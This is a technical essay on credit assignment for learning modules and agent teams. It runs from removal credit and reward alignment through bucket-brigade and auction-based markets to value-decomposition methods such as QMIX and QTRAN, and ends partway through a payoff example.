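Holmström's first-order conditions require each module to receive the full value of any improvement it makes. Removal credit meets this requirement. If $d_i$ is module i's default, its removal credit is

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i}).$$

*Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) gives the same formula, with a fixed counterfactual action in place of the default. The proof of alignment takes one line. The subtracted term doesn't contain $a_i$, so it cancels when module i switches to another behaviour $a_i'$:

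$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

This is why the self-reliant writer's removal credit fell by exactly as much as the system reward.

But the removal credits in the original system, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, sum to 1.70, and the system earned only 0.90. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes the simplest case of this problem, in which an outcome requires the effort of two people. Each person adds the outcome's entire value, so there isn't enough to pay both of them that amount. Here nothing works without the writer, so the writer's credit alone equals the whole reward.

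A developer might try to fix the total by multiplying every credit by the same factor:

$$r_i = G\,\frac{D_i}{\sum_j D_j}.$$

This is the proportional bankruptcy rule with removal credits as claims. Under this rule, the writer's share rose from 0.476 to 0.533 when the writer made the system worse. Rescaling destroys alignment because the denominator includes the partners' credits. The self-reliant writer shrinks the denominator from 1.70 to 1.20, mostly because depending less on its partners lowers their credits.

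The equal-losses rule, which subtracts an equal share of the excess from each module's reward, fails in the same way. Permanently keeping the original factor of 0.90/1.70 preserves alignment, but the rewards no longer sum to the system's reward once a module changes. After the writer's change, they would total 0.635, while the system received 0.80.

The proof also depends on what the developer replaces. If the developer deletes the plan but lets the writer keep the passages that the retriever found with it, the subtracted score still depends on the plan. Suppose a good plan leads to a score of 0.90, or 0.85 with the plan deleted and its passages kept, and a poor plan leads to 0.60, or 0.40 after the same deletion. The planner would then receive a credit of 0.05 for the good plan and 0.20 for the poor one. To avoid this, the developer has to rerun the retriever and the writer from the default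 plan. This takes an additional run for each module. In teams that exchange text, a blank plan can also bias the credit, because the other modules never saw such an input in training.

### When aligned rewards can add up

A better formula for the subtracted term can't generally solve the problem. Suppose every module receives the system reward minus some term that doesn't depend on its own behaviour, $r_i = G(a) - h_i(a_{-i})$. Removal credit is one example. If the n module rewards sum to G, then $nG - \sum_i h_i = G$, and therefore

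$$(n-1)\,G(a) = \sum_i h_i(a_{-i}).$$

Every term on the right leaves out at least one module. So the rewards can add up only if the system reward is a sum of parts that each leave out at least one module. This means the system reward can't contain an interaction among all the modules.

Coalition scores provide a test. For three modules, the interaction among all of them is

$$v(PRW) - v(PR) - v(PW) - v(RW) + v(P) + v(R) + v(W) - v(\varnothing).$$

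A part of the reward that ignores the planner has the same value with and without the planner. Those two values enter this sum with opposite signs, so they cancel, as do parts that ignore the retriever or the writer. The sum must therefore be zero if the rewards are to add up. In the running example it is 0.90 − 0 − 0.40 − 0.60 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 − 0 = 0.20, the same 0.20 that appears only when all three modules work together. Because the sum is not zero, no choice of $h_i$ makes the rewards add up.

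The converse also holds. If the interaction is zero for all behaviours, the equation for the interaction expresses the full system's reward through scores in which at least one module is at its default, and the developer can assemble the terms $h_i$ from those scores. Suppose the complete system scored 0.70 instead of 0.90, which makes the interaction zero, and let p, r and w equal 1 when a module works and 0 when it is at its default. These rewards are aligned and add up:

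$$\begin{aligned} r_P &= 0.10\,pw + 0.30\,r(1-w)\\ r_R &= 0.30\,rw + 0.10\,p(1-w)\\ r_W &= 0.30\,w - (0.10\,p + 0.30\,r)(1-w) \end{aligned}$$

When all the modules work, the rewards are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30. When the writer is at its default, the system scores zero and the writer loses reward to its partners. The planner then receives 0.30 only because the retriever is present, so even these rewards would exceed a reasonable cap.

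The condition is even stricter for two modules, because the system reward must then split into one part for each. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) study a game in *COSAC* where this split is impossible. Two agents each choose one of four actions, and the team earns +1 if both choices have the same parity and −1 otherwise. Neither agent's choice has any value by itself. The interaction, computed for an even and an odd choice by each agent, is 4 or −4, so no aligned rewards of this form can add up to the team's reward.

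Fixed shares avoid the condition because they give a module only a fraction of each improvement. If module i receives $\alpha_i G - h_i(a_{-i})$, the adding-up requirement becomes $(\sum_i \alpha_i - 1)\,G = \sum_i h_i$. When the fractions sum to 1, the left side is zero, so the system reward can contain any interaction. The developer can still subtract a term from one module's reward, but only by adding a total of the same amount to the others' rewards. Modules without private costs don't need the full value of an improvement, so fixed shares remain an option for them, and the remaining disadvantage of fixed shares is noise.

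### Signal and noise

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, use two measures to compare rewards for the members of a team. A set of rewards is factored if, with the others' behaviour fixed, each member's reward ranks its options in the same order as the system reward does. This is slightly stricter than alignment, since a constant reward is aligned but ranks nothing. Learnability is the sensitivity of a member's reward to its own behaviour, divided by its sensitivity to everyone else's:

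$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \partial r_i/\partial a_i \rVert}{\lVert \partial r_i/\partial a_{-i} \rVert}.$$

If every module receives the whole system reward, the rewards are trivially factored, but learnability falls as the system grows. In a system of ten modules, for example, each module might succeed half the time, independently of the others, and add 0.10 to the system reward when it does. Random variation in the other nine modules' results then typically moves the reward by 0.15 (one standard deviation), which is 1.5 times a module's own effect. With a hundred modules that each add 0.01, the typical variation is 0.05, five times a module's own effect. The number of runs needed to detect a module's effect grows with the square of this ratio, so ten times as many modules need about eleven times as many runs.

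Removal credit eliminates the noise in this example by subtracting exactly what the other modules contributed. If the modules interact, a partner's luck also changes how much a module can add, and the subtraction removes only part of the noise. In either case, the subtraction doesn't change the average policy-gradient update. For any term $h_i$ that doesn't depend on the module's action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)\, h_i\big] = h_i \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i) = h_i\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

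because the probabilities always sum to 1. Removal credit and the shared reward therefore push a module in the same direction on average, and differ only in how widely individual updates scatter around it.

Wolpert and Tumer's version of removal credit doesn't need reruns. It sets everything that an agent affects, now or later, to fixed values, recalculates the system reward from the altered record, and subtracts the result from the actual reward. They call this the wonderful life utility and prove that it is factored even when the altered record describes a history that could never have happened. Its learnability is much higher than the shared reward's if the agent affects only a small part of the system. A question-answering pipeline doesn't meet that condition because every module affects the answer. The developer would have to replace the answer with a fixed one, so the grader would return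 the same score every time, and subtracting that score would remove none of the noise from the other modules.

Their experiment suits the method better. Sixty agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night with y visitors adds $y e^{-y/3}$ to the system reward, which is greatest for three visitors. The best arrangement therefore puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh. Agents that learned from the shared reward did significantly worse than agents with removal credit. Removal credit gave quite good results when the default was staying at home, but it quickly gave the optimum when the default was average attendance, spread over all seven nights. Both defaults are aligned, so the difference must come from noise.

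The aristocrat utility, which Deshmukh and colleagues trace to Wolpert and Tumer, also compares the system reward with an average. It subtracts the system reward expected if the module drew its action again from its own policy, rather than the reward under one default. Deshmukh and colleagues extend this to teams that act in a fixed order, where an agent's credit is the expected reward given its action and everything before it, minus the expected reward given only what came before. They estimate both expected rewards by fitting a simple model of the reward to a batch of runs and sampling how later agents would respond.

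They tested the method in simulated teams for which they could calculate the correct credit. With 16 agents, the squared error of credit based on the shared reward was about 30 times that of their method. But more accurate credit improved learning only in the larger teams. They measured learning by regret, the normalised shortfall from the best possible reward. With two agents, regret was lower with the shared reward (0.116) than with separate credit (0.125). The two methods were nearly equal with four agents, and with ten, separate credit had the lower regret (0.102 against 0.125). On these figures, a pipeline of three modules may have little to gain from separate credit unless its modules are much noisier than the simulated agents.

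*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) derives upper bounds on the average squared size of a gradient estimate. When every agent uses the global reward, the noise term in the bound grows with the square of the number of agents. If the learner knows which agents affect which, a sum computed from that dependence graph replaces the square, and this sum can be much smaller in a sparse system. Because these are upper bounds, the actual noise may be smaller in either case.

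### Learning from the system reward alone

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound instead. In their worst case, each of n agents has two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0. An algorithm chooses an action for every agent and sees only the average of their rewards. There is a single situation, no randomness and no sequence of steps. Even so, an algorithm that must come within 0.05 of the best average needs at least

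$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

trials on some problem of this kind.

The proof counts possible outcomes. One trial can return only n + 1 different averages, so m trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ sequences of results. An algorithm without randomness can therefore end with at most that many policies. If coin tosses decide each agent's right action, any one policy is right for about half of the agents, and its chance of being right for nearly all of them shrinks exponentially with n. Unless m is large enough, probably none of the policies the algorithm can end with is good. Bagnell and Ng extend the argument to algorithms that use randomness.

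They illustrate the result with 100,000 traffic lights, which might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, although the minimum given by the formula is only about 2,780 days. For a hundred agents, the minimum is 7 trials. For a dozen or fewer, it is less than one, so the formula gives no useful bound for a typical pipeline of language models.

A single trial would solve this problem if the agents' own rewards were visible. For harder problems, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials can grow as slowly as log n. They assume that each agent directly influences only a limited number of known neighbours and that the learner explores every local situation often enough.

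Removal credit is still subject to the lower bound, because every rerun with a default is another trial. In the worst-case problem, a developer could identify all the right actions by running the system once and then switching each agent's action in turn, but this would take n + 1 trials. Getting below the bound requires additional information, such as a separate grade for the plan, and that can reduce alignment. In another of their experiments, agents maintain a network of computers in which one failure makes neighbouring failures more likely. Agents trained only on their own computer's reward learned much faster than agents trained on the global reward, but they weren't guaranteed to learn the best cooperative behaviour.

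Theory strongly supports using the plain shared reward in a small system. In *Policy Gradient Coagent Networks*, Thomas (2011) studies networks of modules, called coagents, that feed their outputs forward to one another. Each module updates itself using its own input and output and one error signal broadcast to all modules. Together, these local updates follow the gradient of the whole system.

The probability rules explain why. In the question-answering system, the probability of a particular plan, set of passages and answer is the product of three probabilities, one from each module. Its logarithm is a sum of three terms, and only one of them contains the planner's weights $\theta_P$. If the planner receives the question x and writes the plan z, the gradient for its weights is therefore

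$$\nabla_{\theta_P} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_P} \log \pi_P(z \mid x)\, G\big].$$

This is the update the planner would make if it treated the retriever and the writer as part of its environment. It doesn't require working out how the plan influenced the answer. For tasks with many steps, Thomas replaces G with the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better a step turned out than a central critic predicted. Only the critic needs access to the full state of the task.

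The result requires that information flow in only one direction within each decision and that every module receive the same reward. It covers the ordinary gradient but not the natural gradient, a rescaled version that often learns faster. It also doesn't limit how noisy the updates are. Thomas expects the updates to be especially noisy for modules early in the chain, because their effects pass through the random choices of later modules. Optimas, a training method for pipelines, is designed to reduce this noise by learning a separate reward for each module that ranks its outputs as the system reward would.

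### Where alignment stops

Following the whole system's gradient leads at best to a local optimum, which can be very poor when the modules are separate. Suppose the planner can write either keywords or full questions, and the retriever can be configured for either. The system scores as follows.

| | Retriever expects keywords | Retriever expects questions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner writes keywords | 0.30 | 0 |
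| Planner writes questions | 0 | 0.90 |

If both modules use keywords, the system scores 0.30. If only the planner or only the retriever switches to questions, the score drops to 0. Shared reward, fixed shares and removal credit all correctly penalise the switch, because it makes the system worse, even though the system scores only a third of what it could when both modules use keywords.

Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. With factored rewards, the best joint behaviour is always a Nash equilibrium, but so are many inferior ones. Wolpert and Tumer deliberately left simultaneous changes out of their definition of factored rewards. They considered requiring instead that any change that raises every agent's reward also raise the system's, but report that systems can meet this requirement and still quickly evolve to the worst possible result.

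In this example, the modules' initial probabilities determine which format they learn to use. If the retriever treats its input as a question with probability q, the planner's expected reward is 0.90q for writing questions and 0.30(1 − q) for writing keywords. Questions are better only if q is above 1/4. The same calculation applies to the retriever. If both modules start with even odds of using questions, they will learn to use them, but if both start with a 2% chance, they will learn to avoid them. At 2%, both modules will at first try questions together in only about one run in 2,500.

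Modules that learn simultaneously may also fail to reach even the inferior equilibrium. If the planner writes questions while the retriever expects keywords, either module can improve the score by switching, but if both switch at once, they are still mismatched and the score stays at 0. Training one module at a time removes this problem, but it can't move the system from keywords to questions. The developer has to change both modules together to do that, and ten modules with two options each have 1,024 possible combinations.

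## Simulations of modules inside a single agent

Removal credit requires a second run with one module switched off, but an agent walking down a street can't repeat the walk. Since the 1980s, researchers have simulated agents whose internal modules must learn from the single reward the agent collects as it goes. Some designs estimate each module's share of that reward from experience. Others let the modules buy and sell the right to act, so that their payments pass the reward back to the modules that made it possible. Most of these simulations are small and now of historical interest, but their worlds are so simple that the researchers often knew the correct credit and could check the results against it.

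### Estimating each module's share

In *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, Rothkopf and Ballard (2010) modelled an agent that pursues several goals at once, like a person who runs for a bus while dodging pedestrians. Each goal has its own module, which receives only the information relevant to that goal. The module learns Q-values, which are the total future rewards to expect from taking a certain action in a certain situation. The modules share one body, so the agent adds up their Q-values for each action and favours the actions with the highest totals.

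To learn its Q-values, a module needs a reward of its own, but the agent observes only the global reward G. Each module therefore keeps an estimate $\hat r_i$ of what it earns in each situation, and updates it at every step on which it is active:

$$\hat r_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\hat r_i + \beta\Big(G - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat r_j\Big).$$

The sum covers the other active modules, and the step size β lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is the global reward G minus the other modules' estimates. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1.0 while a food module estimates its own reward at 0.2 and a predator module estimates its own at 0.4. For the food module, the bracket equals 0.6, so with β = 0.1 its estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.24. For the predator module, the bracket equals 0.8, and its estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.44. Each estimate rises by a tenth of 0.4, the difference between G and the sum of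 the two original estimates, and both keep rising until they add up to G.

They would settle at 0.4 and 0.6, but only because they started at 0.2 and 0.4. If they had started at 0.4 and 0.2, they would have settled at 0.6 and 0.4, with the same total. When two modules always run together, the agent can learn only the sum of their rewards. To separate them, it must also run them in other combinations. If modules A and B earn 0.5 together, A and C earn 0.6, and B and C earn 0.7, then A must earn 0.2, B 0.3 and C 0.4. Rothkopf and Ballard therefore require enough independent combinations to determine every module's reward, and they conclude that a varied mix of tasks helps the agent to learn.

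Varying the situations without varying the combinations only partly solves the problem. The agent can learn that eating adds 1 to the reward, but a constant can still move from one module's estimate to another's without changing any total. Adding a constant c to a module's estimate doesn't change its preferred actions, but it shifts its values by c/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.1 in the reward becomes an error of 2 in the value. The modules then have to relearn their rewards when the agent regroups them.

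The first test was a foraging game on a 5 × 5 grid, adapted from earlier work in which every module received its own reward. The agent earned 1 for each item of food and 0.5 for each step on which it avoided a predator that was chasing it. Each episode lasted 50 steps and used three of 15 food sources and one of 5 predators, chosen at random, so four modules were always active. The estimates approached the true rewards with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.2, but not with a step size of 0.5, and the agent collected less in that case.

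Rothkopf and Ballard's condition for convergence is (k − 1)β < 1, where k is the largest number of modules active at once and β is the step size. For four modules, β must therefore be below 1/3. At β = 0.5, each module corrects its estimate by half of the unexplained reward, so the total correction is twice as large as it should be. An error of 0.4 becomes −0.4, then 0.4 again, and never shrinks. At β = 0.2, the four modules together remove 80% of the error with each update.

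With a fixed step size, a module with a good estimate can also unlearn it when running alongside modules with bad ones, because all their estimates receive the same correction. Rothkopf and Ballard tried a version in which the modules with the most uncertain estimates take the largest steps, and it learned faster than with any fixed step size.

In the second test, a simulated person walked along a path with litter and obstacles on it. Three modules handled staying on the path, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter, and two or all three were active in each episode. The true rewards were 0.8 for being on the path, 1 for avoiding obstacles and 4 for picking up litter. The modules started from random estimates and learned good approximations of these rewards within 1,000 episodes, using a step size of 0.1.

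In both tests, Rothkopf and Ballard built the global reward by adding up separate rewards for the modules, so there was a correct division for the rule to find. The question-answering system has no such division, because 0.20 of its 0.90 appears only when all three modules work together. Suppose a developer ran the writer alone, with each partner, and with both partners, using each combination equally often. With one estimate per module and a small step size, the estimates would fluctuate around the best compromise, which is 0.25 for the writer, 0.20 for the planner and 0.40 for the retriever. These add up to 0.85 instead of the full system's 0.90, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

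### Modules that take turns

In an older design, the modules take turns instead of working simultaneously. Samejima, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *Inter-module credit assignment in modular reinforcement learning*, gave each module i a responsibility $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1, with all responsibilities summing to 1. A module's responsibility is high when its internal model predicts the environment's current behaviour better than the other modules' models do. If the only reward arrives at the end, the last module receives it, and the earlier modules that helped make it possible have nothing to learn from.

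Samejima and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reward for handing the task to a module with good prospects. If $V_i$ is module i's estimate of future reward and $x_{t+1}$ is the next situation, the modular rewards $r_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i \lambda_i(t)\, r_i(t) = r(t) + \gamma \sum_i \big[\lambda_i(t+1) - \lambda_i(t)\big]\, V_i(x_{t+1}).$$

Suppose module A hands over completely to module B. A's responsibility falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 0 to 1, so A receives the actual reward $r$ plus $\gamma[V_B(x_{t+1}) - V_A(x_{t+1})]$. When A updates its values in the usual way, $V_A(x_{t+1})$ cancels out, and the value A learns for the previous state is $r + \gamma V_B(x_{t+1})$. A therefore gets credit for leaving B in a good position, even if A never receives an actual reward.

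The constraint does not specify which modules receive the imaginary reward. The uniform version gives it to every module, while the backing-up version gives it only to modules whose responsibility is falling, since they are finishing a subtask. In one test, the agent chased four targets on a 7 × 7 grid whose edges wrap around. Each target moved in a different direction, and the agent had to catch them in a fixed order, receiving a reward of 10 only for the fourth. The backing-up version reached near-optimal play faster than a method that divided the agent's overall prediction error in proportion to responsibility.

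In the other test, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, and it was rewarded only near the top. The proportional method rarely succeeded within 200 trials, because the module in charge near the top learned about the reward but the one in charge near the bottom didn't. The uniform version did better, and the backing-up version learned fastest.

This method takes the responsibilities as given, whereas Rothkopf and Ballard's rule has to find out which module earned the reward. The method therefore misplaces credit wherever the responsibilities are wrong. It also uses a weighted sum that includes expected future reward, rather than dividing the reward actually received.

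### The bucket brigade

Module A would learn much the same thing if B transferred reward to it for the situation that B takes over. The bucket brigade in John Holland's classifier systems used such transfers, which were meant to reward the early rules that *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes as "setting the stage" for later success. Each rule has a condition, an action and a number called its strength, which indicates how useful the rule has been.

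At each step, the rules whose conditions match the current situation bid in proportion to their strength. The winners act and pass their bids to the rules that won at the previous step. A reward from outside goes to the rules that are active when it arrives.

Suppose rules A, B and C always fire in that order, C then earns a reward of 1, and each rule starts with a strength of 1 and bids a tenth of its strength. In the first run, each rule gives up its bid of 0.1. A and B get 0.1 back from the rule after them, and C receives the reward, which leaves it with a strength of 1.9. In the second run, C bids 0.19, so B gains 0.09 and ends with a strength of 1.09. In the third run, B bids 0.109, and A gains strength for the first time. The reward moves back by one rule per run. After many runs, all three rules have a strength of 10 and bid 1, and each gives up exactly as much as it receives.

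Parasites are rules that gain strength by firing alongside useful ones. Suppose rule D fires at the same time as A and does nothing useful. The algorithm divides the strength that B passes back equally between the rules that won at the previous step, so A and D receive 0.5 each, and A's strength falls to half of what it was. To reward the right rule, B would have to identify which of the two had helped it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out that this is a lot to expect of a tiny fragment of a program, which is why Holland's system needed a fixed rule for passing strength back. Some researchers stopped rewarding individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, judging each set by its overall performance, which amounts to a shared reward.

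### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum kept the market but changed what the modules trade. In his Hayek machine, introduced in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), modules trade only the right to act on the world and collect the reward. One module owns this right at a time. At each step, the owner sells it to the highest bidder, which acts, keeps any reward that arrives, and then sells the right again. Modules that run out of money disappear, and new ones enter.

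With property rights, a module can no longer collect a payment just by being active at the right moment, as it could under rule D, because it has to buy the world first. A module that pays 0.6 for a situation worth 0.6 and changes nothing can expect to sell it for only 0.6. If it does damage, it sells at a loss. It makes a profit only if the next buyer will pay more than it did, or if it earns a reward from outside.

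Money is also conserved. If the owner at step t pays $p_t$, earns $r_t$ and sells for $p_{t+1}$, its profit is $r_t + p_{t+1} - p_t$. Adding up all the profits cancels every price except the first, which goes to the original owner of the world. The market as a whole therefore takes in exactly the reward the agent earned. The rules prevent a module from creating money, but they don't cap its profit. A module that buys cheaply from a seller that undervalues the situation keeps the whole profit.

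Baum argued that the price of a module's action becomes an estimate of the future reward from using it, that the auction chooses the module with the highest estimate, and that a new module can enter only if its expected performance is better than that of its direct competitors. He tested Hayek on Blocks World, a simulated planning task in which the agent moves blocks to copy a given stack, with subproblems that resemble the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Baum's 1999 paper reported that Hayek solved more complex problems of this kind than any earlier learning algorithm had. Hayek learned to solve arbitrary Blocks World problems efficiently only when given simple features and intermediate rewards. The intermediate rewards remove part of the credit-assignment problem.

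### The cloned Vickrey society

For two decades, nobody proved that such a market leads to good decisions for the agent as a whole. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved this for a version of the market with a different auction and duplicated modules. Each of the modules can do one thing, such as moving left, and learns only how much to bid for the right to do it.

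The auction is a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This makes it best for a module to bid what the right is worth to it. Suppose it is worth 0.8. If the highest rival bid is 0.6, any higher bid wins, and the module pays 0.6 and gains 0.2. If the highest rival bid is 0.9, the module is better off losing. A bid of 0.8 wins in the first case and loses in the second, and no other bid can do better.

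The worth of the right depends on what the next owner will pay for it. The winner at step t gains

$$\text{reward} + \gamma\,(\text{highest bid at } t+1) - (\text{second-highest bid at } t).$$

The formula doesn't conserve money. Suppose the highest bid at the next step is 100 and the second-highest is 0.6. The buyer pays 0.6, but the seller receives 100, so the seller's action appears very valuable. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

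The remedy is to give every module at least one clone that can do the same thing. If both bid what the right to act is worth to them, the highest and second-highest bids are equal, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Duplicates are therefore useful here, although they reduce removal credit to zero.

By the theorem, it is a Nash equilibrium in such a society for every module to bid its optimal Q-value, the total future reward if the module acts now and the society acts optimally afterwards. Since the highest bidder acts, these bids lead to the best possible decisions. However, the winning module makes no profit on average, because it pays exactly what the right to act is worth. Since all the modules' profits would be about zero, a developer would have to look at their bids to see how much each one contributes.

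The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria or guarantee that learning will reach this one. Chang and colleagues give an example with two modules whose actions are worth 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the worse module wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to displace it. Adding clones doesn't prevent this in principle. If the first module still bids 100, its clone bids 1, and both copies of the second bid 0, no module can gain by changing its bid. But in practice clones share a bidding network, so when a module inflates its bid, its clone does too. This raises the price the winner pays, and the module learns to bid less.

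The main experiment compared three payment rules on a chain of six positions. The society started at the left end and earned 0.8 if it reached the right end within 20 steps.

| Payment rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Bids without clones | Bids with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Near zero | Positive, less accurate than credit-conserving Vickrey |
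| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | Near the true values, but with a bubble | Near the true values, but with a bubble |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Near zero | Close to the true values |

No society without clones found the best policy. Under the plain Vickrey rule, the module for moving left outbid the module for moving right, although the reward was on the right. The credit-conserving rule with clones learned fastest. Without clones, that rule failed because the seller receives only the runner-up's bid, so the value passed back shrinks at each step along the chain.

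Chang and colleagues then applied the credit-conserving society to more complex tasks. In one, it learned to rotate and shift distorted images of digits until a fixed classifier could recognise them, averaging a score of 0.933 out of 1. In another, it chose among three trained skills to open a door and reach one of two goals. When the researchers switched which goal earned the reward, the society adapted significantly faster than a single network that chose among the same skills. The researchers suspected that the market's feedback was more local, so a change in one place disturbed less of what the modules had already learned.

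### Changing one module's feedback without the others'

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) test this suspicion in a follow-up paper, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*. Their example is a restaurant where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burrito. If the meat makes customers ill, the second cook should change what he does, but the bad reviews shouldn't make the first cook stop heating tortillas.

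Credit assignment is called modular if, given the record of the run and the modules' current state, one module's feedback contains no further information about another's. This can be tested without any training by drawing the learning algorithm as a graph of its calculations and looking for a hidden quantity that feeds into the feedback of several modules.

In this analysis, each module controls one possible action. Policy-gradient methods fail the test because the probabilities of the actions must sum to 1, so every action's update contains the same normalising sum. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, because that sum enters the feedback for several decisions. Methods that look only one step ahead pass, as long as the run never reaches the same situation from two different situations. The modules must also not share weights if they are to remain independent. The cloned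 Vickrey society meets these conditions.

A planner, a retriever and a writer with separate weights avoid the problem of the normalising sum, because each has its own set of actions. They still have the problem of the shared total if a developer trains all three on the final score, because the writer's mistakes then also affect the training of the planner and the retriever.

Chang and colleagues trained agents on short sequences of decisions and then altered the task so that only one decision had to change. The market adapted faster than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in all nine variants. The gap was widest when the last of three decisions had to change, with the market 13.9 times as efficient as PPO. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action was also slower than the market. It first unlearned the two correct earlier decisions and then had to relearn them.

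In another experiment, agents learned one task, then a second, and then returned to the first. The market relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO. PPO with separate networks did about as well as the market, so keeping the weights separate seems to have mattered more than keeping the feedback separate. A developer whose planner, retriever and writer are already separate models may therefore have some of this benefit without a market.

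### From simulated modules to language models

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a general version of these markets and proposes using language models as the traders. In a "deep market", the whole state passes from one owner to the next, as in the Hayek machine. No module can bid more than its wealth, so one that has lost its money can't start a bubble. The current owner pays a small rent, which discourages it from holding on to the state. With language models, the state would be a written chain of reasoning, each owner would add a step to it, and human feedback would set the final reward.

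Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's new proposal is a wide market, which splits the state into separate goods. A language model might buy the right to read only part of the text, so it would have to judge the value of that part alone, and the payments would show more precisely whose contribution was useful. This is difficult because goods can be worth more together than apart, which often makes it intractable to compute prices at which supply meets demand. It also isn't clear how to decide what each module owns if the modules see only part of the state. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments and say that precise theoretical results are the most pressing need.

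*Economy of Minds* (2026) implements the simpler kind of market. Its agents all use the same language model with fixed weights and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a condition for when it may act, a bid and a store of wealth. Successful agents serve as templates for new variants. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the researchers applied the system to tasks in mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design. Credit determines which prompts survive and are used to make new ones, so false profits could do lasting damage, as they did in Baum and Durdanovic's economy.

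### Credit needs a model

All of these methods depend on some prior idea of how the modules produce the reward. Abram Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that this is unavoidable. A learner that makes a prediction can see from the outcome how the prediction should have been different. After acting, though, it sees only the result, and doesn't know which action was responsible or what would have happened otherwise. So it needs a model that predicts the consequences of its actions, even if the model predicts only the expected reward. For example, a company that loses money can improve because it understands how sales, product quality and production costs affect its profit.

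Demski describes this part of his essay as intuitive and conjectural, and he acknowledges that policy-gradient methods are an important exception. As his example of the chief executive illustrates, they can work without information about which module caused what. But their updates are noisy, and the noise averages out only if similar situations recur. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a learner needs a model to assign credit without so much noise.

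The simulations fit this version. Rothkopf and Ballard's model consists of the assumption that the modules' rewards add up to the shared reward and a record of which modules were active. Samejima and colleagues use the modules' predictions of the environment to decide which modules are responsible. In a market, each bid is a prediction of what the situation will be worth.

Demski also warns that a learner must keep its pursuit of reward from influencing its predictions, because modules may otherwise profit from making them wrong. This is hard in a market, where a bid is both a prediction and an offer of payment. Under the bucket-brigade rule without clones, the modules on Chang and colleagues' chain saved money by bidding almost nothing, so almost none of the final reward reached the modules that made earlier moves.

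## Simulations of agent teams that learn to decompose a joint value

Rothkopf and Ballard's modules could divide a shared reward because it was a sum of separate rewards. Research on teams of simulated agents started from the same assumption and has since tried to relax it. Each agent, such as one soldier in a battle, is a module with a limited view of the world, and the whole team receives a single reward. The agents train together in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state of the game, but afterwards each agent has to act on only what it can see.

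Many of these methods estimate a joint value $Q(u)$, the total future reward expected if the team takes the joint action $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ in the current situation. Comparing every joint action to find the best one is impractical, because ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. Value decomposition learns one value function $Q_i$ per agent and a rule that combines them into an estimate of the joint value. The rule is used only during training, and afterwards each agent takes the action with the highest value under its own $Q_i$.

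### The individual-global-max condition

This works only if the agents' separate choices together form the team's best choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this the individual-global-max condition:

$$\arg\max_{u} Q(u) = \Big(\arg\max_{u_1} Q_1(u_1), \dots, \arg\max_{u_n} Q_n(u_n)\Big).$$

The condition doesn't require the agents' values to sum to a particular total, and it doesn't cap them. It is also weaker than alignment because it concerns only the best joint action. If an agent's partners depart from that action, the condition allows the agent to raise its own value while harming the team.

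The simplest way to meet the condition is to make the joint value a sum, as in value decomposition networks (VDN):

$$Q(u) = \sum_i Q_i(u_i).$$

If each agent maximises its own term, the team maximises the sum. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a full sum isn't necessary for this. QMIX, a method introduced in *QMIX* (2018), requires only that the joint value never fall when one agent's value rises:

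$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

For example, the joint value could be the product of two positive agent values, so that each agent's contribution depends on the other's. A monotonic rule like this is very close to alignment, but it ties each agent's value to the estimated joint value instead of the actual reward. If the estimate is wrong, an agent can follow its value function and still reduce the team's reward.

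### A game that misleads both agents

Son and colleagues showed this with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and the team receives the following reward.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

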